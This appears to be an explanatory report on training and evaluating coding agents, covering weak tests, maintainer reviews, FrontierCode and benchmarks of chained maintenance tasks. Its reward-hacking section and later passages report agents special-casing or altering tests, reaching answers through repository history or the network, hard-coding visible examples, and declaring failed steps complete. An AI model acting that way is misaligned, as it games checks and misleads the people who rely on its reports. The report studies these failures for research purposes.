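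If α is less than β, training discourages the feature. Suppose the note-taking app has a function that saves notes, and offline support needs a slightly different version. Changing the shared function could break existing tests, while pasting a modified copy leaves the old code unchanged. If 30% of rollouts change the shared function and pass 50% of the time, and the rest paste a copy and pass 60% of the time, the average advantages are −0.14 for changing the function and +0.06 for copying it. Training would raise the pass rate but also increase code duplication in the project.

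Researchers could test how training affects code quality by asking maintainers to review patches the same model wrote before and after training, without telling them which is which. Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Snowflake reports such a review.

### Tests that a wrong patch can pass

The usual validation of a training task checks that its tests fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterward, but not that they would reject a wrong patch. Snowflake therefore audited 21,099 tasks from three public data sets, of which 17,861 had passed the usual validation. For each task, an AI agent with access to the reference patch, the tests and a command line tried to write a plausible but wrong fix and ran the tests on it. On 5,351 of the validated tasks, or 30%, the wrong fix passed the tests.

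The share of undeserved rewards in training may differ from 30%. The agent was looking for loopholes, whereas a model in training benefits from one only if it happens to write a patch that exploits it. But the agent may have missed some loopholes, and a long training run gives a model many more chances to find them.

Snowflake tried to repair the tasks in two ways. First, it rewrote issues that left out something the tests checked, then kept only tasks whose issue, tests and reference patch agreed. This left 7,500 tasks, or 42% of those that had passed validation. Second, it had the agent strengthen the weak tests, which produced 4,889 usable tasks.

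As the previous section showed, both repairs improved results on held-out tasks. The model trained with stronger tests did better after 200 steps than the model trained with the original tests did at any point in 350. The formula may explain this improvement. If the feature is correctness, β is the chance that a wrong patch passes. Stronger tests lower β, so each update favors correct patches more. The held-out scores are good evidence that the models fixed more bugs, but because they also came from tests, they don't show whether a maintainer would want the fixes.

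### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A coding agent might write special cases for the test inputs, alter the tests or copy a known answer. At the extreme, it passes the tests without solving any of the problem. The Amaranth patch is borderline, because an agent could write it just by misreading the request.

Shortcuts can spread quickly during training. If 5% of rollouts use a shortcut that always works, and honest attempts at the same task pass 40% of the time, the average advantage is +1.15 for the shortcut and −0.06 for honest attempts. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the shortcut's advantage rises to about +3.0. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the tasks the model is least able to solve honestly.

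Here, training sharpens an unwanted skill. In the Snowflake run where nearly every rollout came to search the repository's history, the model could already do this before training, and training turned an occasional action into a habit. Training can't reinforce a shortcut that never appears in the rollouts, but a run with more rollouts is more likely to include even a rare shortcut.

Hacking also distorts evaluation. Snowflake audited 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. In 19 of them, the agent took a shortcut through the repository's history or the open network, which raised its score by 15 points. Developers can close a known shortcut, but finding others usually requires examining how the agent got its result.

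### What maintainers say about patches that pass

In March 2026, the evaluation organization METR published a study that directly compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided on GitHub whether to merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

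Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this assumption with the other 31. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one of the 27 issues those patches covered. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents than a normal one.

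The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Most of the rejected human patches must have been close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way there.

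On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The published counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their code on about 21% of issues.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to account for the gap.

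### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code. Others didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. So the 24-point gap reflects incorrect code as well as problems with style or design.

Patches failed for a different mix of reasons from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many more of its attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

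GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker. Models with nearly the same test score can therefore write code that differs a lot in how acceptable it is. The developers trained these models in many ways that they haven't disclosed, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning caused any of these differences.

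### Is the gap growing?

Test scores rose faster than maintainer scores between the oldest and newest models, but METR calls this weak evidence. The table shows how both results change with the choice of data, with standard errors in parentheses. A positive number in the last column means test scores rose faster.

| Data | Test score minus maintainer score, in points | Difference in yearly improvement, in points |
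|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the difference in yearly improvement falls by more than half when GPT-5 is left out (third row). The standard error is then about three times as large as the difference itself. The difference reverses for scikit-learn.

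The trend also depends on measuring growth in percentage points. The unadjusted figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year around an average of 56%, while acceptance rose by about 13 points a year around an average of 21%. Relative to their averages, acceptance grew slightly faster than test scores.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each agent submitted one patch and had no chance to revise it, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The study used one harness and one benchmark, whose human patches changed about 17 lines on average. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR's *Research Update* had found a similar gap in an August 2025 pilot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 issues,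 but none of the 15 patches that METR's own staff reviewed was ready to merge.

### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Having maintainers review every patch is too slow for routine testing. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote down their standards in advance. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 repositories that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

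Each task comes with a list of criteria. Blockers are the ones that would stop a maintainer from merging a patch, such as a bug, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover matters such as readability and style that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. The score is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker

score = weighted share of all the criteria that the patch meets, otherwise

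Ordinary tests check behavior, and commands check that the project builds and follows its formatting rules. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model judges qualities such as readability. When a valid patch uses different function names from those in the tests, another model adapts the tests.

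One task from a C++ project is to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the code. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The output is what the maintainer wanted, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch scores zero even though, unlike the one-line Amaranth patch, it behaves correctly.

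At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Since each set contains the smaller ones, these figures imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, assuming the model ran with the same settings throughout. The 13.4% therefore reflects the selection of hard tasks, and the model could already do most of the easier ones.

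A day later, Scott Wu of Cognition reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 29.3% on Diamond.

### Why the versions don't form a trend

Compared with version 1.1, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

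Cognition tested the same models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The drop ranges from 9 to 27 points, so no single correction would make the versions comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the two versions separately. Version 1.1 had already changed the rules by giving zero to runs in which the model unfairly looked up solutions on the internet.

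The latest result is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It scored 49.1%, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Both scores are for version 2.0, so they can be compared with each other, but not with the 13.4% from June, because the tasks, the criteria and the way of selecting hard tasks all differ.

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on version 1.1 to 28 points on version 2.0. Stricter criteria may have exposed quality differences that the older version missed, but the new tasks are also larger, and the overall scores don't separate the two effects.

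Scores can be much higher when only tests count. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks, each a change that the company's engineers had already merged, nearly all from one codebase with millions of lines. Judged by hidden tests alone, the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three tries. The tasks differ from those behind the 49.1% result and the agent had more attempts, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of maintainers' standards. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a high pass rate on a company's own tests as the share of patches its reviewers would approve.

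FrontierCode has its own weaknesses. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable. Cognition also sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare them. Lu and colleagues describe the benchmark's main accuracy figure inconsistently, once as 81% fewer wrong patches accepted than in SWE-Bench Pro and once as 81% fewer grading errors of every kind than in other leading benchmarks.

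A maintainer's approval also doesn't prove that code is correct. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because review found subtle edge cases. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. A blocker like the one for LOG_WARNING is also a prediction about what will make later changes harder, and FrontierCode scores the patch without testing that prediction on any later changes.

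## Whether agents can keep building on their own code

When a maintainer predicts that a patch will make later changes harder, the direct way to test the prediction is to attempt those changes on the patched code.

Most coding benchmarks don't test whether agents can keep building on their own code, even when their tasks are long. In a long task, such as one of SWE-Marathon's builds, the agent gets one request and one grade, however many hours it works. In a long-lived project, each request starts from the code that earlier requests left behind. For example, a single task might be to add offline support to a note-taking app. A project would go on to add shared folders and then encryption, and people's old notes would still have to open after every change. An agent can discard a poor design during a long task before anyone depends on it, but in a long-lived project somebody has to work around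 the design or replace it.

### Compounding

The risk of failure compounds across the requests in a project, as it does across the decisions within a long task. If an agent handles 90% of requests correctly and any failure spoils the project, it gets through ten requests about 35% of the time. But that assumes requests succeed or fail independently, which they rarely do.

An agent's success rate on single requests can't predict its success rate on whole projects, partly because some projects are easier than others. Suppose an agent handles every request correctly in half of its projects and 80% of requests in the other half. Its average is 90%, but it handles ten requests in a row correctly in about 55% of projects. A bad early decision can also lower the chance of success on every later request, though an agent that notices the mistake may be able to repair it.

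### What a single-task reward leaves out

In the training runs described so far, the verifier scores one task and the rollout ends. Two patches that pass the same tests get the same reward, even if one of them makes the next change twice as much work.

In an earlier example, pasting a copy of the note-saving function passed the tests 60% of the time, and changing the shared function passed 50% of the time. Suppose four later requests also affect how the app saves notes, and each succeeds 80% of the time if there is one function to change and 70% if there are two copies to keep consistent.

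| First patch | Average reward on the first task | Expected successes over all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the shared function | 0.5 | 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7 |
| Pastes a copy | 0.6 | 0.6 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.4 |

Training on the first task alone favors the copy, while rewarding all five tasks together would favor the shared function. These numbers are invented, and the problem is serious only if patches that pass their tests make later work harder in practice.

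### Chains of dependent requests

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it, version by version, to Lua 5.5. Each of the 574 steps has its own instructions, its own verifier and a limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left at the end of the previous one, whether or not that code passed. Most verifiers also retest earlier behavior, and the agent can fix old mistakes in later steps. A run solves the task only if every step gets full credit.

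Nine models attempted each task four times. Six of them are shown here:

| Model | Runs that solved the whole task | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
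| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

No model solved 38 of the 69 tasks. The gap between the top two models is well within the margin of error.

If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would have completed a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time, so its successes must be concentrated in certain runs. For example, one task asks the agent to build a tool that processes Ethereum transactions and then update it through 14 versions of the Ethereum rules. The share of the 36 runs that passed a given step ranged from 8% to 44%. If the steps were independent, a run would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of passing all 14, but three runs did. These were the only runs to pass the thirteenth step.

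Across all models and tasks, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. A large difference would appear even if failures didn't cause more failures, because a weak model on a hard task fails most steps whatever code it starts from.

The low solve rates also have causes other than trouble maintaining code. Averaged over the first fifth of each task, only 54.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far. Tasks that start from nothing require a complete working system in the first step alone, and the reference solution for one of them is about 37,000 lines of C. In the 18 tasks about making code faster, the agent had to beat the reference solution's speed at every step. In 88% of the failed steps in those tasks, the agent's code gave correct output but wasn't fast enough, and a developer might well have accepted it.

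The clearest sign that agents struggle with evolving requirements comes from the 20 tasks that, like the Lua one, follow successive versions of a standard or tool. Across all models, agents solved these tasks in 2.9% of runs, compared with 13.9% for moving old projects to newer frameworks. But Zeng and colleagues didn't run the later steps from a correct starting point, so their results don't show how much of the failure came from inherited mistakes and how much from the difficulty of the later requests.

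### How failed steps ended

Agents rarely ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had a language model classify their final messages in a sample of 2,157 steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but still stopped, with a median of 66 minutes left.

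An agent's report of success was weak evidence that the step had succeeded. When an agent claimed to have finished and named no shortcoming, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. Its steps had failed 26% of the time after such a claim and 43% of the time overall.

Many agents had tested their work only against their own understanding of the request. On a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. That kind of element was covered by 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones. In successful runs, agents more often found an independent check. During one migration, an agent compared the new application's responses with the original's, noticed that an unrequested upgrade had changed two of them, and reversed the upgrade.

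These failures resemble those of Mehta and colleagues' base model, which tested its equation solver against its own mistaken assumption. Training changed that habit on single tasks, and the change would probably help even more in a chain, where an undetected mistake becomes part of the next step's starting code.

### The same request from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated inherited mistakes from difficult requests. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once starting from its own. The request, the model and the hidden tests stay the same, so the effect of the starting code is

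Δ = average of (Y_A − Y_D)

where Y_A is 1 if the agent succeeds from its own code and 0 if it fails, and Y_D is the same for the developers' code.

Five coding systems, each tested with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the runs that would later build on the agent's own code did 1.8 points better, so the later loss is unlikely to be chance. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

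When success also required every test from the earlier changes to pass, the gap rose to 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's own starting code passed those earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
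| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and hasn't already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the 21.9-point gap arises because an agent that inherits failing tests has to fix those failures as well as do the new task. But agents' success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower when they started from such code. For example, in a Python library for reading code patches, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines and lost the line endings. When its next task was to make a related part of the library accept text, it reused that logic and failed again. The same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' version.

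When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so any remaining disadvantage is probably small. Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mainly failing tests rather than code that is hard to build on.

But many of those tests failed because the agent hadn't completed the earlier task. Depending on the system and model, agents solved between 14% and 53% of the first changes. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding step. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, which can happen when an agent picks a different name from the developers. The tests were also hidden from the agents. In a real project, someone would probably notice that a feature didn't work before asking for the next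 one, and the tests would usually be in the repository for the agent to run.

Passing the earlier tests didn't always mean that later tasks would succeed, either. One task was to make a scheduling library run under Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Code added later relied on the file-wide definitions, so the third task succeeded on the developers' version and failed on the agent's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code to fit their own version.

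### When the earlier code passes its tests

In June 2026, Patel, Hou and colleagues found in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* that agents' code can make later work harder even when it passes its tests. Their method, CodeThread, takes an issue from an existing repository benchmark, empties certain functions in the project, and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The rewritten code has to pass every test of existing behavior without already fixing the issue. The agent then tries to fix the issue twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the original human version.

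Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the change in success rate, in points, when the agent built on its own version:

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (adding features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

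Several of these differences are tiny in absolute terms. Each change in the Multilingual row comes from a single task, and FeatBench had only 16 tasks that all four models could attempt. The full results are more convincing. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on only one version of the code, and in about 292 of them it was the human version. Across all runs, the average loss was about 5 points.

Ordinary measures of the rewritten functions' length and complexity didn't predict which version would do better. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code would raise an error. Existing tests may not cover that case, but the next change may depend on it.

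That explains only part of the loss. A language model examined 262 cases in which the agent's rewritten code behaved differently from the original and only the human version led to success. It traced the failure to the difference in behavior in 21% of these cases. In most of the others, Patel and colleagues don't know why the agent failed.

The contrast with SWE-Maintain probably comes from several differences between the studies:

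| | SWE-Maintain | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines | 78 in ten languages, including large, established ones |
| Agent's first job | Making a real change | Rewriting existing functions |
| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four older models |
| Effect when earlier tests pass | +2.7 points | About −5 points |

Project and task size may matter most. CodeThread's full results show an average loss of about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's second patch typically changes one file, and about 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where it changes five on average. SWE-Maintain's changes are small, with a median of one file and 17 lines. When only the new task is counted, SWE-Maintain's interval after the earlier tests pass runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, which includes a 3-point loss. The two studies' results may therefore be consistent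 for small changes, but only CodeThread tests many larger ones.

The two jobs are also more closely connected in CodeThread, where the agent rewrites code that the issue is likely to involve. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes are functionally independent of the earlier ones. CodeThread's filter also removes rewritten code that happens to fix the issue, which excludes some cases where the agent's version would have helped. Newer models may also write better code, but the two studies had no models in common.

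The disagreement matters for training. If agents have trouble building on their own code almost entirely because of failing tests, then single-task rewards that improve correctness and penalize regressions should remove most of the trouble. If problems remain in larger projects even when every test passes, those rewards don't account for them.

### Many rounds toward a known target

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the work over more rounds. The benchmark uses 100 pairs of earlier and later versions of Python projects, separated by an average of 233 days and 71 commits (recorded changes). One agent looks at the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, each time building on the previous round's code.

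The score depends on how many tests the code passes after each round. Let n₀ be the number that the starting version passes, n* the number that the target version passes, and n the number that the current code passes. The progress a is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

If the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, then passing 130 gives a = 0.6, and falling to 90 gives −0.1. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

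EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both get 0.6. With γ = 2, the first still gets 0.6 but the second gets 0.77, so steady improvement scores higher than a fast start that stalls.

Among the 20 models tested, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. But most models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without ever breaking a test that had passed, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. These results are less bad than they may seem, because the risk of a regression adds up over many rounds. An agent with a 93% chance of breaking nothing in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only about a quarter of the time, assuming the rounds were independent.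 The programming agent also wasn't allowed to run tests, which developers normally use to find regressions.

EvoScore measures maintainability indirectly, because an agent that is better at each individual change will score higher even if its code is no easier to extend. Unlike SWE-Maintain and CodeThread, *SWE-CI* doesn't repeat the later work starting from human-written code.

Chen and colleagues compared the finished code with the human version on successfully solved problems. Most models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the human programmers, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index based on features such as the number of paths through the code. The lower scores may indicate poorer structure. But SWE-Maintain and CodeThread both found that common measures of code complexity poorly predicted when an agent's code would cause later failures, so the scores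 are weak evidence of practical problems.

### An operating system in eight days

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from a much larger project. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), an installer and a login screen. It can save files permanently, connect to a network and display windows.

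This is evidence that agents can build on each other's code at a large scale. The project ran for eight days, more than three times the longest time limit for a whole task in *Multi-step SWE*, with many agents working at once. If it took 1,000 changes and each had a 1% chance of leaving a fatal fault that nobody repaired, the system would work only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the agents must have found and fixed most of their serious mistakes.

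The demonstration doesn't test whether agents can maintain the system after building it. The agents worked toward one goal, and no users depended on earlier versions. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) noted that Anthropic had published neither the system nor its source code, so outsiders couldn't judge the code's quality or security. A single success also doesn't show how often agents would succeed. A useful follow-up would be to ask new agents to make a change, such as adding support for another kind of processor, while keeping every existing program working, and then to make further changes for a year.

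Other work with the same model comes closer to maintenance. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the model helped rewrite a service from Python into Rust, after which the service started about 26 times faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it helped engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such work has to preserve what users rely on, but a successful migration doesn't show how easy the new code will be to change.

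*Multi-step SWE* tested Claude Fable 5.1, not 5.2, so its best score of 18.5% may already be out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, version 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and version 5.1 scored 56.3%.

### Measuring and rewarding later success

These studies all test finished models, whose developers combined many kinds of training. None compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether RLVR makes a model's code easier or harder to build on.

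CodeThread's method could be adapted to test whether RLVR changes how easy a model's code is to build on. A base model and its RLVR-trained version would each rewrite the same functions, and researchers would keep only the cases where both rewrites passed the existing tests. A third model would then attempt the next change on each rewrite. Because the same model would attempt both changes, any difference in the results would come from the code it started with, not from the trained model's greater skill at the next task.

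Training on chains of dependent requests would make the reward reflect problems that early code causes in later steps, but it would be expensive. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first in tasks built from scratch, so a chain of eight such steps would take about six hours per rollout. Giving a reward only when every step passes would also waste many rollouts. If a model had a 2.9% chance of solving each chain, the average rate for Xiaomi's MiMo 2.6 Pro, about 79% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success and so provide no training signal.

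Averaging the rewards of the steps would give partial credit, as the benchmark's Lua task is already set up to do. But GRPO would then apply the same advantage to every token in the chain, so a good early design could lose probability because of an unrelated bug six steps later. A more precise method would credit each step k of an n-step chain with its own reward and those that follow:

G_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_n

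Here r_k is the reward for step k. A late bug would still lower the credit for the early design, but an early failure would no longer count against good work done later. In the note-saving example, the first patch would earn an average of 3.7 for changing the shared function and 3.4 for pasting a copy, so training would favor the version that is easier to maintain.

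## Unclear requirements and rewards for what tests cannot check

Rewarding a whole chain of requests still requires a verifier at every step, and someone must decide what a step should produce before anyone can write its verifier. Developers spend much of their work deciding what each step should produce.

A problem can be hard without being unclear. Suppose the note-taking app has to merge edits from two phones so that no typed character disappears and both phones end up with the same text, whatever order the edits arrive in. This is hard to build, but the request leaves little to interpretation, and an automated test could check a solution on millions of random edits.

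A request can also be easy to implement but unclear, such as "let people export their notes". One reasonable program would produce a PDF for printing, another a folder of text files that other apps can open, and a third a backup that restores everything on a new phone. All three could be free of bugs, but two would be useless to the person who asked.

A good developer would first look for signs of what that person wants. If a support thread is full of complaints about lost phones, for example, the person probably wants the backup. Without such clues, the developer should ask. The developer then has to decide how much to build. A backup is useless without a way to restore it, but it may not need to include notes that other people have shared. The developer should probably stop before redesigning the settings page that holds the new button.

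The difference between hard and unclear shows up in a simple product:

chance of acceptance = chance of picking the right reading × chance of programming it correctly

Suppose the three readings of the export request have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an agent can program any of them correctly 95% of the time. If it programs the most likely reading, it succeeds 47.5% of the time. Perfect programming would raise that only to 50%, while asking which reading was meant would raise it to 95%. Asking a question would hardly help with the merging problem.

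Questions also take the user's time. If answering takes two minutes and a wrong program wastes an hour, a question about the export request prevents about 28 minutes of waste on average. If one reading were 97% likely, a question would prevent less than two minutes of waste, so the agent should proceed without asking.

### What happens when the task becomes checkable

To turn the export request into a training task, someone has to write tests that check for a particular file in a particular format. A careful task builder will state the format in the request, since otherwise good solutions would fail. Mehta and colleagues and Snowflake both added such details. This makes the reward more accurate but removes the uncertainty that the developer would have had to resolve.

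If the task builder leaves the request vague, the tests reward one reading of it. The model can then learn to guess what test authors usually want, which may not be what users want.

Training can even discourage an agent from asking questions. Suppose 20% of rollouts stop to ask which format the user wants, nobody answers, and they get zero reward. The other 80% guess and pass 47.5% of the time. The average advantage is −0.78 for asking and +0.20 for guessing. If a simulated user answers the question and the agent then passes 95% of the time, the average advantage becomes +0.77 for asking and −0.19 for guessing.

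Reinforcement learning with a program as the verifier could teach a model to ask users about unclear requirements. Designers would have to give each simulated user a realistic preference that the request doesn't reveal. If the preferences were always surprising, the model would learn to ask about everything. The same setup could serve as a benchmark, with a small penalty for each question.

### Building for cases the agent can't see

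*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests the related skill of meeting a whole requirement when the examples illustrate only part of it. In each of its 25 tasks, a coding agent (the builder) works on another agent, a program that uses a language model for a recurring job such as translating scientific PDFs. In the ten Creation tasks, the builder starts from an empty folder. In the ten Editing tasks, it adds abilities to an existing product, and in the five Optimization tasks, it tries to raise a working agent's score on a benchmark.

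For Creation and Editing, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions of its work and receive scores and feedback on those two cases, but it has no customer to question. Wang and colleagues then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases, which also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. An agent that crashes, runs out of time or produces nothing usable gets zero for that case. Otherwise, a language model grades the result from 0 to 100 against criteria drawn from the requirement. The average scores were:

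| Builder's model | Creation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Builders often fitted their work to the visible cases. Eleven Creation runs finished development scoring at least 90 on those cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of the eleven had hard-coded the two examples. In an Optimization task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the agent look for keywords and follow a ready-made plan for each kind of task it had seen. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

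More examples didn't reliably help. On two Creation tasks, Wang and colleagues gave the builder zero, two or four example cases and repeated each build three times. Going from zero to two raised the scores by about 30 points, but going from two to four left one unchanged and cut the other from 33.5 to 15.2.

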